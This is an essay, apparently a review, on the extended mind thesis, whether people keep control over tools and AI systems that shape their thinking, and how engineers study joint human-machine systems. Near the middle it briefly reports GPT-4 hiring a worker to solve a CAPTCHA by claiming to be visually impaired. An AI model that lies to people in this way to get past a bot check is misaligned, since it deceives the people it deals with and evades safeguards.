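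Clark replied that connecting a notebook to a person is not supposed to make the notebook think. A single brain cell does not think either, but it is part of a system that does. This answers the charge that he has made pencils intelligent, but it doesn't show which connected things are parts of the system. To settle that, both sides need some account of what makes a process mental.

Adams and Aizawa say that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink on paper means something only because people have agreed that it does. Clark answers with the example of someone who pictures a Venn diagram, the overlapping circles that stand for sets. The circles in her imagination have their meaning by convention, just as they would on paper, yet she is obviously thinking. In a doctoral thesis, O'Regan argues that even if mental states must have meaning of their own, this cannot settle whether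 outside things are parts of the mind or only enable it to work. He concludes that neither side has a decisive argument left.

Robert Rupert's alternative is embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily on a person's surroundings but happens inside her. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, the two camps differ over whether some of what people call the environment is literally part of the mind. Rupert thinks his view accounts for the same facts with less upheaval. He also attacks the comparison between Otto and Inga. Someone who has memorised one set of word pairs often finds it harder to learn new partners for the same words, because the old pairs interfere. Otto can write a new address under an old one as easily as on a blank page, so his notebook shows no such interference. If something must behave as human memory does to count as memory, the third premise is false.

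Defenders of the thesis say the comparison was never meant to be so detailed. Clark later wrote that the notebook's "coarse functional role" has to be similar enough to that of memory. Much then depends on how coarse the comparison may be, since a very detailed one excludes every notebook, and perhaps some unusual brains, while a very loose one includes nearly anything useful. Experiments seem unable to settle how detailed the comparison should be, because both sides already agree about how Otto behaves. Engineers who study joint cognitive systems can leave the question open.

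### Tools that differ from the brain

Richard Menary and John Sutton defend a later version of the thesis, which gives up the idea that a tool must resemble the brain. They accept that notebooks and memories work differently, and think this is why notebooks are worth having. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes this "second wave" of the theory, in which a tool extends thinking by adding something the brain lacks. In one of its examples, an actor can switch between many roles because props, plot diagrams and stage positions help him remember them. *From computers to cultivation* calls this the complementarity principle, and gives the example of using pencil and paper to multiply large numbers.

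To multiply 777 by 999 on paper, a person writes down 6,993, 69,930 and 699,300, and adds them to get 776,223. Her brain supplies the small products, such as 9 times 7, and recognises what to do next. The paper keeps the three long numbers in order, which most people do badly in their heads. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark, who describe the inner and outer contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary".

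This version survives Rupert's point about memory because it doesn't depend on notebooks behaving like brains. But it loses the parity principle's simple test, and "deeply integrated" needs explaining. In a 2015 paper, Richard Heersmink treats integration as a matter of degree and proposes several dimensions for assessing it, including how information flows between a person and a tool, how reliable and lasting the connection is, how much she trusts the tool, how fluently she uses it and how well she understands the information in it. He also considers how far she has adapted the tool to herself and how far using it has changed her own abilities. A tool can score high on one dimension and low on another. For the question of who decides, this is more useful than a verdict of "part of the mind" or "not part of the mind", because a person can trust a tool without understanding the information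 it gives her.

### Two spreadsheets and a language model

Suppose the manager built her project spreadsheet herself and opens it whenever she considers an investment. When she changes jobs, her successor inherits the file. A third manager has no spreadsheet and instead asks a large language model, a system such as ChatGPT that has learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. The table applies the four conditions and then Clowes's requirement to each case.

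| Condition | Spreadsheet she built | Spreadsheet she inherited | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rarely acts without consulting it | Yes | Often | Depends on the person |
| She can get at the information easily | Yes | Yes, though she may not understand it | Yes, though answers can vary |
| She endorses it automatically | Usually | Often, with less reason | Often, but she shouldn't |
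| She endorsed it in the past | The assumptions, but not each result | No | No |
| She can inspect and revise it | Yes | Yes, with effort | Only in part |

Constant use reflects a person's habits, so it is weak evidence of a tool's quality. The successor may consult her spreadsheet more regularly than the first manager did because company policy requires it. Someone also meets this condition by asking a language model about every investment, but not by asking it only now and then.

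The notebook, the spreadsheet and the language model are all within easy reach. But the address Otto needs is in his notebook before he looks for it, and the manager's discount rate stays in cell B1 overnight. A language model usually composes its answer when someone asks, and may give a different one tomorrow, so there may be no stored answer that the person could already have believed. An answer she saved, or a document of her own that the model searches, is closer to Otto's notebook. The manager's successor has a different difficulty, because she can find the number in B1 at once and still not know why it is 7 per cent.

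Otto doesn't check his notebook, and the first manager probably doesn't check her formulas each morning. Her successor may be just as trusting, although, like the organisers of the Hobart Cup, she has less reason to be. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically endorse what a language model produces. A person who uses one well therefore fails the third condition, automatic endorsement, and the model is something she consults, not an extension of her mind. The paper prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term "AI extenders", which does not require automatic endorsement. Oddly, this means a careless user comes closer to having an extended mind than a careful one. Whether a person checks the model's output or simply endorses it also affects how much control she keeps.

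The fourth condition is hard to meet even for the user who built the spreadsheet. She endorsed the discount rate, the expected returns and the formula, but she had not seen the result, +16, until the program calculated it. The rate may be one of her beliefs, as Otto's address is one of his. The calculation is more like rotating a shape on the screen in Tetris, which is processing that happens outside the head. Her successor endorsed neither the rate nor the formula, though she could go through the file cell by cell and make it her own. A language model's user cannot do the same, because other people chose the training text and she has seen almost none of it.

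Clowes's requirement separates the spreadsheets from the language model most clearly. Both managers can click on a cell, read the formula and change it. The user of a language model can question an answer, ask for sources and correct a mistake within the conversation. But she can't open the model's internal settings and find the one that made it favour 7 per cent, and the company that runs it can replace the whole model without asking her. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, adds that, beyond an initial check, people should be able to keep re-evaluating an AI system after it has become part of how they think, and to decide whether to go on using it.

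*The extended hollowed mind* argues that calculators and search engines carry out procedures or find information, while language models can also bring evidence together, argue and evaluate. In the manager's case, a model can choose the discount rate and give reasons for it as well as apply it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a separate category for this kind of work, "midtended" cognition, between creation that a person directs from within and the processes that extended-mind theorists describe.

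### A language model with a notebook

Clark has since asked whether a language model can itself have an extended mind. In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark describe Digital Andy, a system they built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into 7,931 paragraphs. An embedding model converted each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When a user types a question, an app converts it the same way, finds the 20 paragraphs whose numbers are closest, and sends them with the question to one of OpenAI's GPT models. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model uses a store of text outside itself, much as Otto uses his notebook.

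When Smart and colleagues switched the search off and told the model to impersonate Clark, it still answered many of their 20 test questions reasonably well. It had apparently absorbed much of Clark's work in training, whereas Otto has no record of the address outside his notebook. They decided that this difference was not a serious problem for the comparison. If Inga looked up an address that she could also have remembered, the notebook would still guide her, and a person who multiplies on paper may be able to do the same sum in her head. The search also affected some answers. The model could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when the app searched by paragraph.

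The other difficulty is that Digital Andy's model never starts a search, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself because he wants to go to the museum. The app receives the question, fetches the paragraphs, calls the model and shows the answer, so one could just as well describe the model as part of the app's process. Smart and colleagues therefore conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though they add that the three disagree about how much this matters and that the stated view is Smart's. They think models that start their own searches and use other software may avoid this problem, and AI agents do both.

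Their paper does not settle whether a language model can be part of its user's mind. Clark discusses people's use of these models in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) and describes building hybrid thinking systems as part of human nature. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports his view that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that make delegated thinking add to their own abilities instead of wearing them down, and that they should be as careful about which mental work they let AI do as about what they let into their own minds.

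*Doom Researching* also distinguishes several kinds of delegation, which show what such care might involve. A researcher who has AI find a reference or convert a unit still makes the judgements herself. If she has it summarise papers she would otherwise have read and compared, she hands over part of the reasoning. If she lets it determine which questions matter and what to conclude, she has very little left to do. The manager could similarly distinguish between converting a currency, summarising a sales forecast and deciding whether to invest.

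### Whose decision it would be

If the thesis is true, it supports the view that tools extend human judgement, but only for some tools. The spreadsheet that the manager built, understands and regularly relies on is a good candidate. Its arithmetic would be part of her reasoning, so she would have done more than approve its result. Its mistakes would also be hers. If she had left out the fourth year by mistake, she would be like Twin Otto, who goes to the wrong street because of his own false belief. Her decision would be a bad one, but she would still have made it.

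The loan officer's case lacks this support because she did not build the credit score, never endorsed what went into it and cannot inspect or revise it. She may accept the score automatically every time, but Clark and Chalmers did not treat automatic acceptance alone as sufficient.

The thesis also barely addresses the parts of a decision that come before and after the reasoning. If the finance department set the discount rate, that choice is still the department's, even if the spreadsheet is part of the manager's mind. Clark and Chalmers do suggest that, if the thesis is right, interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that much of this holds even if Rupert is right that a tool only supports thinking. Anyone who disrupts a system that a person is reasoning with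 would still owe her a justification in proportion to what she loses.

It is also unclear who is at the centre of an extended system. Clark has put the person there, and *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his view that thinking is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". The same review proposes a reverse arrangement, in which a machine is at the centre and people supply some of the processing. The reasoning about Digital Andy suggests that the loan officer could be in this position, although Smart and colleagues do not discuss such cases. The process begins and ends with the bank's software, and she sees only what it shows her. If that is enough to make a language model part of an app's process, she may be closer to being part of the bank's system than the score is to being part of her mind.

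## Does a tool that is part of the mind stay under the person's control?

Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he accepts what he reads in it without checking. But a person must be ready to question a tool to oversee it meaningfully. If both claims are right, people have less control over a tool the closer it comes to being part of their minds.

### Trusting a tool like a memory

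Clark's later wording of the condition leaves some room for a person to doubt the tool. As *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes it, information from the tool should "not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", and the person should find it about as trustworthy as a clear memory. But people question even clear memories when they have cause. A woman who distinctly remembers locking the back door, and then finds it open, stops relying on that memory, even though it is part of her own mind. She could treat a tool the same way, accepting what it displays until something looks wrong.

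In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen treats this kind of acceptance as a form of trust. He argues that people can trust an object by no longer questioning whether it will do its job. A climber stops worrying about her rope, for example, and someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the events it lists without checking them. Most philosophers reserve trust for agents, who can have goodwill towards us.

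A person can endorse a tool and still check it, because she can do the two at different times. The climber trusts her rope while she climbs, but she can inspect it on the ground and throw it away after a bad fall. The manager could likewise test her spreadsheet every few months and rely on it in between.

A practical problem remains, because the person has to recognise a cause for doubt when she meets one. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on, doesn't question it while everything seems to go well, and could hardly find her way without it. She would presumably notice if it directed her into a river, but not if every route were five minutes longer than necessary, so her readiness to doubt protects her only from errors she can still notice.

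### Supports that serve someone else

Some tools are designed to hide reasons for doubt. Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, use "scaffolding" for any outside structure that changes the mental demands of a task, such as a slide rule or a month planner. Scaffolding is hostile when that change undermines the interests of the person doing the task and serves someone else's. A badly designed calendar that makes people miss appointments is not hostile, because nobody gains from it.

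If Otto's notebook says that his nephew owes him £500 and the nephew rubs out a zero, Otto will read "£50", trust it and accept the smaller sum. The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees that someone could exploit Otto by altering his notebook, but expects such manipulation mostly in one-to-one dealings with a lot at stake. Changing the maps in an underground station would be a lot of work to misdirect one passenger. Someone who wrote a deliberately false phrasebook could not know who would use it or how to profit from it.

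Timms and Spurrett accept these points but deny that they cover every case, and their main counterexample is the slot machine. On early mechanical machines, a patient player could watch the reels and estimate the odds. In an electronic machine, a random number generator picks the result and the reels only display it. Suppose each of three reels appears to have 20 stopping points, one of them a jackpot symbol. A player would estimate the chance of a jackpot at 1 in 8,000 (20³). If the generator draws from 60 numbers for each reel, and only one corresponds to the jackpot symbol, the real chance is 1 in 216,000 (60³). Designers can also assign many of the spare numbers to the blanks beside the jackpot symbol, so the reels often seem to stop just short of a win. The 1984 patent describes the aim as a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it has.

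The player has to decide whether to keep playing. Near misses may keep her at the machine, though not all researchers accept this, and the display misleads her about the odds in any case. Casinos can also target individual players. In 2005 one company planned to estimate how much each player could lose before giving up, and to send an employee with vouchers shortly before that point. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos began sending credits straight to the machine. This weakens Sterelny's argument, because the casino profits from every player and can choose when to intervene with each one.

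Philosophers who study these harms do not generally regard outside supports as bad. In their *Introduction* to a collection on the subject, Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025) say that they and their contributors all think such supports add a great deal to people's mental lives.

### Intentions with two sources

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a similar problem with software that a company can change remotely. A diner wears glasses with cameras, a small speaker and an AI system that knows her tastes. She has ordered fish and is hesitating over the wine when a voice in her ear suggests "Txakoli Generative". She orders it. It suits the meal and she might have picked it herself, but the same is true of two other wines on the list, and the maker of this one had paid for promotion. The company could promote a different wine tomorrow, to her alone or to everyone, and the glasses would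 look and sound the same. Otto's nephew had to get hold of the notebook to change it, and he may have left a visible mark.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the diner's state of mind "midtention", a hybrid of her intention and the software's contribution. It occurs when a generative system's output becomes part of how a person intentionally makes something, and she keeps some sense of being its author. They compare it to a speaker searching for a word to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it because it is what he meant.

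They point out that feeling like the author of a result does not guarantee that it is authentically one's own. Heersmink treats adapting a tool to oneself as a sign of integration, but with generative AI the company does much of the adapting, and it may do so to suit its investors as well as the user. They also discuss a smart tennis racket that corrects a player's movements. She may feel that she is playing without interruption, although the racket is predicting her movements and intervening in ways she isn't fully aware of. The feeling that a tool is doing what one wants is therefore weak evidence of control. Relying on that feeling is also risky, since the diner accepts the suggestion precisely because it feels like her own.

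### Extenders and their risks

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) asks what changes when the tool itself does some of the thinking. It defines a cognitive extender as something physical or virtual, outside a person, that works closely enough with her to improve her thinking. If she loses it, she loses all of that improvement and can end up worse off than before she had it. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

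Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for a person A whom a tool E extends, and A + E for a person and a system that collaborate. Unlike a collaborating system, an extender has no autonomy. A person who sends off a novel and gets back a finished machine translation has outsourced the work. If she instead translates interactively with the program, learns where it fails and corrects sentences that make no sense, the program extends her. If she knows a little of both languages, Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect her to do much better this way than she or the program could alone.

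This example suggests that someone can still check a tool that is closely integrated with them. But they also say that users need not understand how an extender works, just as nobody needs a keyboard explained. That may be true of the translator, who can judge the sentences she gets, but not of the loan officer, who has no independent way to judge a score.

They sort the risks into five groups:

- People may lose abilities they no longer use, and be in danger if the extender fails.
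- Interfering with an extender, or removing it when its user can no longer pay, may harm her more than an ordinary loss of property would.
- Manufacturers may leave responsibility with users, as software licences usually do.
- A system that models its user in order to help her think could also monitor and manipulate her.
- Schools and employers will have to decide whether to test people with their extenders or without them.

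The first risk directly affects control because an extender becomes harder to give up as a person comes to rely on it. By definition, if she switches it off, she loses at least everything she gained from it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend designing extenders so that people can remove them without being disabled by the loss.

### When the person is the component

In *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Smart uses the term "human-extended machine cognition" for cases where people extend a machine's cognition, rather than the reverse. The devices that connect people to online services also let those services draw on people's abilities. He gives the example of VizWiz, which lets blind people send a photograph to strangers and receive a description almost immediately. The strangers help the blind person find out what is in front of her. If a program that could not interpret photographs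 sent them the same pictures, they would do the same work, but as part of the program's process.

The question of control doesn't depend on whether machines can think, since a person can be a component in a process whether or not the process amounts to thought. Someone who doubts that machines can think may also doubt that there is any machine cognition for people to extend, but Smart expects that many materialist philosophers will not rule out machine thought.

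A person may also not know that she is part of a larger system. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that people connected to large networks of AI systems can become "nodes" in them, giving and receiving feedback, without knowing how far the network extends or who else is part of it. Schneider mentions a case in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 told the worker that it was visually impaired, and the worker had no way of knowing what the job was for.

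A person who uses software as part of their mind can look the same from outside as a person who serves as a component of a system, because both sit at a screen and exchange information with software. Asking who starts the process, whose goal it serves and who can end it helps to tell them apart.

| Person | Who starts the process | Whose goal it serves | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with her own spreadsheet | She does | Hers | She can |
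| Blind user of VizWiz | She does | Hers | She can |
| Slot-machine player | She does | Partly hers, mainly the casino's | She can, but the casino works against it |
| Loan officer | The bank's software | The bank's | The bank |
| Worker who solved the CAPTCHA | GPT-4 | That of the people who gave GPT-4 its task | The same people |

The loan officer can resign and the worker can refuse the job, but that ends only their own part in the process. The bank would find another officer, and the shopkeeper would still be denied the loan.

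The slot-machine player is harder to classify. She starts every game and can walk away, but the casino tries to keep her from considering it. Her ability to stop gives her little control if she never asks whether she should. The answers to the three questions can also change over time. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Reko, who buys a digital assistant to organise his work, his children's hobbies and his messages to friends. It helps at first, but later he feels that it is making his choices. He set the original goal and could still switch the assistant off, but someone who asked the questions only on the day he bought it would have missed the change.

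### Whose mistake is it?

If the manager's spreadsheet is part of her mind, the missing year that made her reject a good project was her own error. It seems fair to hold her responsible for it, because she would take the credit for a good decision. Hernández-Orallo and Vold think that whatever an extended person creates should belong to her alone, and that people who stay in control of their extenders would plausibly remain responsible. Users would also have less reason to check their tools if they could always blame them.

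Whether the spreadsheet is part of the manager's mind may determine whose error it was, but not whether she is to blame, because a mistake can be a person's own without being her fault. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car has made her own error, but few people would blame her unless she had reason to doubt her memory and said nothing. By the same standard, the manager is to blame if −213 should have made her suspicious and she could have checked it.

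Telakivi and colleagues also separate the question of whether a device is part of someone's thinking from whether it is part of her as an agent. They define a moral agent as someone who can choose freely, can use moral reasons to work out what she ought to do, and is motivated and able to act accordingly. Riku, one of their invented characters, can't read other people's emotions and often upsets them without noticing. A helmet that detects emotions makes him responsible for his behaviour in situations where he wasn't before. Jari buys a device to improve his memory, but it starts to supply memories of events that never happened. He reasons from them in good faith, and Telakivi and colleagues conclude that the device has undermined his moral agency.

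They are inclined to count Riku's helmet as part of the agent and Jari's device as something outside him that gets in his way, although both devices feed information into their users' reasoning. This can look like drawing the agent's boundary to suit the verdict. They reply that agency depends on control, so it is reasonable to include what gives a person control and leave out what takes it away. But then we have to know who is in control before we can say what belongs to the agent, and we can't work that out from the extended mind thesis. Jari might still be responsible for choosing the device if he knew the risks, much as a drunk driver is responsible for drinking.

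Employers could also abuse the idea that an extended person is responsible. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that where the law forbids a fully automatic system or requires a human in the loop, companies would have an incentive to use an "extended" person instead. They call such people extended "zombies". The loan officer might be one if the bank needs her mainly to put her name on decisions, and less for her judgement.

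### Who earns the credit for a belief?

Virtue reliabilism holds that a person knows something if and only if she believes it and her belief is true because of her own cognitive abilities. Some philosophers have argued that the internet could greatly increase what people know, since its contents might count among their beliefs just as Otto's notebook entries do. Smart uses virtue reliabilism to challenge them. A person who relies on Wikipedia usually wrote none of it, so her abilities don't explain why what is stored there is true. She does use her abilities when she looks something up, picks a source and decides to accept it. The belief she then forms may be knowledge, but it is an ordinary belief in her head, not an extended one.

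A manager who built her own spreadsheet can claim more credit for its results than one who uses a tool that other people made, because her skill helps explain why the results are right. The second manager can earn credit mostly by choosing the tool well and checking what it produces, and she does neither when she accepts its output without question.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, draw a related line between delegating research and offloading a belief. A person who tells an AI system to collect the arguments, and then makes up her own mind, has delegated. Belief offloading has three conditions:

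- she adopts a belief because of what the system produced;
- she reasons from it or acts on it;
- it lasts, and goes on guiding her in other situations.

In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to shop and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She shops there for months and comes to see herself as a Waitrose customer, although she would have chosen the cheaper ALDI if she had thought about it. If the chatbot had compared prices and distances and left the choice to her, she would have offloaded only the search.

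A friend's recommendation could have had the same effect. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system does more than pass on a belief someone already holds, because it frames the matter in a way the person would not have arrived at by herself. Good teachers do that too, so the distinction is less sharp than they suggest. More usefully, they point out that a person can meet the first condition while feeling that she decided entirely for herself, so asking her whether she made up her own mind would not show whether she had offloaded the belief.

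### Treating the person and the AI as one

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, conclude that people should not treat AI only as an outside system to restrain. If AI already shapes what people notice and how they frame their choices, it has influenced the judgement they need to supervise it. The researchers propose aligning the person and the AI as a single unit through "co-regulation", in which each constrains the other. People would keep setting goals and making value judgements, while the AI found patterns and combined information. The AI would also show its sources and uncertainty, and prompt users to verify answers when the stakes are high. Such prompts might have helped the taxi driver, who trusts her app until something looks wrong.

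They suggest measuring how closely the two are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, which is how much one can learn about the person's decisions from the AI's. But mutual information is symmetric:

I(person; AI) = I(AI; person)

This measure has the same value whether the person follows the AI or the AI follows the person, so it cannot show who is leading. Gutoreva and colleagues also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, which would do more to identify users who merely copy. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework and that turning its concepts into measurements is an open problem.

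A more basic objection is that accountability needs at least two parties, one who answers and one who can demand an answer. The shopkeeper wants to know whether the officer ignored a warning, the modellers built a poor score or a supplier changed it last week. He can't learn any of this from the statement "The human-AI system made an error." The statement also leaves out the company behind the AI, which can change the AI without consulting the person who uses it. Gutoreva and colleagues observe that it becomes hard to tell who is responsible when people let an opaque system judge credibility for them, but they present this as a reason for their approach.

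They could reply that the single unit is meant for design and measurement, and that people remain responsible, as their own division of labour implies. But then someone in the unit must still be able to question the AI's part in it, even though, by their account, the AI has already shaped that person's judgement.

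## How do engineers study a person and a machine as one system?

Engineers began to study joint cognitive systems in the early 1980s, mainly to prevent accidents in places such as nuclear power stations and aircraft.

### Why they looked beyond the interface

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down while its operators struggled to work out what was happening. *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (Baxter, 2011) cites the accident as an example of the failures that became more common as organisations introduced computers and automation badly. Industrial systems were also becoming more complex, and the usual models of their operators were too simple because they described people as only receiving information and responding to it.

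Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist, and David Woods, who worked at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, proposed an alternative in *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted in 1999). They defined a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. Their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems* leaves knowledge out of the definition. Bade's *Cognitive systems* (2008), a review of the book and its sequel, reports that a system now counts as cognitive if it can change its behaviour in the light of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends", which roughly means keeping order where things would otherwise drift into disorder. People, organisations and some machines meet this definition. A person using a tool is a joint cognitive system, and so is a group of people working together.

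An engineer who studies an interface treats the person and the machine as separate and asks how well information passes between them. At the shopkeeper's bank, she might find that the loan officer reads every score correctly and never presses the wrong button, even if the bank is turning away many solvent shops. To discover those refusals, she would have to study what the officer and the software do together, including whom they lend to and how they handle applications the designers did not foresee. Hollnagel and Woods call this joint action "co-agency".

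They also warn that an easy-to-use interface can still restrict people too much. If a program offers only a few buttons or menu items, its users have to behave like automata, and "the user-friendly interface becomes a strait-jacket". Such an interface works in the situations the designer expected but makes it hard to do anything else. The officer's two buttons, for example, leave no room for a smaller loan.

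Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. An engineer in this tradition would ask whether Otto reliably reaches the museum with his notebook, and what happens when a page is smudged. Baxter explains that the boundary of a joint system depends on its purpose and on what the analyst wants to find out. An analyst investigating one refusal might include only the officer and the software, but one investigating why the bank refuses so many small shops would also include the credit committee that chose the cut-off. Both boundaries can be useful, so engineers don't have to decide whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

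They mainly ask whether the system keeps control, meaning that it can steer a process towards a goal and bring it back after a disturbance. A system can do this even if the person in it has little control. For example, the bank's lending could stay on target even if the officer signed everything. Bade quotes Hollnagel and Woods as saying that a joint system often has the same purpose as its human part, but that organisations may have purposes of their own.

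Hollnagel and Woods distinguish tools that amplify a person's abilities from tools that interpret the world for her. With an amplifier, she still deals with the process itself, but an interpreter handles all communication between her and the process, so she may understand only what it displays. An officer who reads the shopkeeper's accounts with a program that highlights unusual months is using an amplifier, while one who sees only a score is relying on an interpreter. Hollnagel and Woods want designers to build amplifiers, and they warn that the more sophisticated a computer becomes, the more likely people are to use it as an interpreter.

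### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and qualified commercial pilot, observed airline crews on more than 100 flights. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes one small task that crews perform before every landing. The account is simplified and based on an airline's manual for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, and it does not record particular flights.

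An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight, and below a certain speed they no longer produce enough lift. To fly more slowly, the crew extend panels called slats and flaps from the wings, in stages. The safe speed for each stage depends on the aeroplane's weight, so the crew need a new set of speeds for each landing.

About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying looks at the weight display. If it shows 121,600 pounds, she opens a booklet at the card for 122,000. The card lists 227 knots as the minimum speed with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees as well, and 128 for landing. She puts the card where both pilots can see it and slides four markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of her airspeed dial. She reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot who is flying repeats them and sets the bugs on his own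 dial. As the needle approaches each bug, he calls for the next flap setting and she moves the handle.

Hutchins points out that speed bugs do nothing to improve a pilot's memory, though people usually call them memory aids. With them, the pilot only has to see how close the needle is to a marker, instead of remembering 152, reading the dial and comparing the two numbers. Hutchins concludes that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, through the card, the bugs, the spoken numbers and the pilots' own memories.

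Pilots also use the instruments in ways nobody planned. A fifth, salmon-coloured bug marks the target speed on the final approach, and its base is about ten knots wide. If the needle points at any part of the base, the pilot knows without subtracting that the speed is within five knots of the target. An engineer who wrote the specification for a Boeing airspeed indicator told Hutchins that the specification did not state the width of the base. An engineer who studied only the instrument would not have learned of this use.

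Adams and Aizawa could object that a cockpit stores speeds but only pilots remember them. Most of Hutchins's analysis would still hold if he said the cockpit "stores" speeds instead of "remembers" them, because he traces where each number comes from and who can check it.

It also helps show which mistakes the crew are likely to catch. If one pilot sets a bug at 125 instead of 152, the two dials disagree. But if she opens the booklet at the card for a much lighter aeroplane, both pilots set their bugs too low, and comparing the dials doesn't reveal the mistake because both settings come from the same wrong card. To catch it, the pilots have to notice that the speeds seem low or compare the weight on the card with the weight display a few inches above it.

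### How time affects control

Speed bugs let the crew do a calculation while they have time and use it when they are busy. Time is also central to the contextual control model, which Hollnagel published in 1993. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2001), in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, describe its four modes:

| Mode | How people choose what to do next |
|---|---|
| Strategic | They plan for long-term goals and consider what each action requires and leads to |
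| Tactical | They follow known rules and procedures, and plan a short way ahead |
| Opportunistic | They react to whatever is most noticeable, such as an alarm, or fall back on habit |
| Scrambled | They act urgently and without a plan, perhaps in panic |

Suppose the crew of an MD-80 are at cruising altitude. They discuss a storm near their destination, choose a backup airport, and work out how long their fuel would let them wait. This is strategic control. When they begin their descent, they follow the usual landing procedure, which is tactical control. Then they accept an air traffic controller's offer of a shorter route, which leaves them 12 minutes instead of 25.

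The crew have slipped into opportunistic control. Nobody has set the speed bugs, the radio and the weather both need attention, and the pilot flying calls for flaps when the aeroplane feels slow. When a stall warning sounds, their control becomes scrambled, and one pilot grabs the throttles while the other reaches for the flap handle, without either saying a word.

In Hollnagel's model, the more time people think they have, the more control they have. A wrong action in scrambled mode uses up time and leaves the goal further away, while a right one has the opposite effect. For example, if the pilot flying recovers speed and climbs away from the runway, the crew have time to react to one thing after another, then to follow the procedure for an abandoned landing, and eventually to set the bugs and decide whether to try again. Experience, support from the organisation and the design of the instruments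 also affect control.

Stanton and colleagues tested the model on 24 teams of four people, about three-quarters of them students, who ran a simulated gas network for an hour. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to a mode. The teams changed mode 280 times, all but five times to a neighbouring mode, as Hollnagel had predicted. They fell into scrambled control 47 times but came out of it 45 times. Teams in one room spent more time in tactical control than teams whose members worked in separate places.

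This is good evidence for the order of the modes, although a second researcher checked only three of the 24 recordings. The evidence that time causes the changes is weaker, because the experiment did not give some teams more time than others.

The model suggests that a person who steps in only when an alarm sounds is at a disadvantage, because she has little time and probably reacts to whatever the alarm points to. Stanton and colleagues cite research suggesting that good control-room engineers avoid this by looking for information before anything goes wrong. A loan officer with ninety files a day also has little time, only about five minutes for each, and the most noticeable thing on her screen is the word "decline".

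### Machines that give answers

Designers can put a person in a weak position even when she has plenty of time. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a hypothetical "computer consultant" modelled on the expert systems of the day, which applied specialists' knowledge to problems such as medical diagnosis. The user starts a session, enters the data the machine needs, and can then accept or override its solution. Designers judged such a program by how often its solutions were right. Woods argued that they were in effect using the person as an interface between the machine and the world, since her job was to collect data for it and filter out its bad answers.

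When users rejected a program's answers, designers tended to see the users as the problem. Woods cites a 1983 proposal to let doctors enter facts they thought important even if the program would not use them. This resembles what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, because entering those facts would not affect the diagnosis.

Filtering can be difficult too. A program may list several diagnoses with a number for each, and the user must decide whether to act on the most likely one or on a less likely one that would be more dangerous to miss. She can also misread the numbers. If the program's method can only rank the diagnoses, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 do not mean that one is twice as likely as the other.

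Woods also quotes a complaint about software for designing integrated circuits. The program lays out the circuit by itself but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. He doesn't know why it put anything where it did, so he has to think the whole problem through from the beginning. Woods and Hollnagel later turned the lesson into a law, which Bade quotes: two parties are not cooperating if one of them does everything.

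Woods wanted machines to help people understand and solve problems for themselves. He drew on Alty and Coombs's studies of university computer users who went to human advisers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, which often solved a narrower problem than the user had. In the better meetings, the adviser and the user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. A good adviser could also answer questions such as "What would happen if I did this?" and "Does it have side effects?"

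Woods recommended treating a machine's output as evidence to weigh, and he stressed that its value depends on how the designers set up the machine. Suppose that 1 per cent of a factory's pumps are faulty, and that a monitor detects 95 per cent of the faulty ones but also raises an alarm for 5 per cent of the sound ones. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

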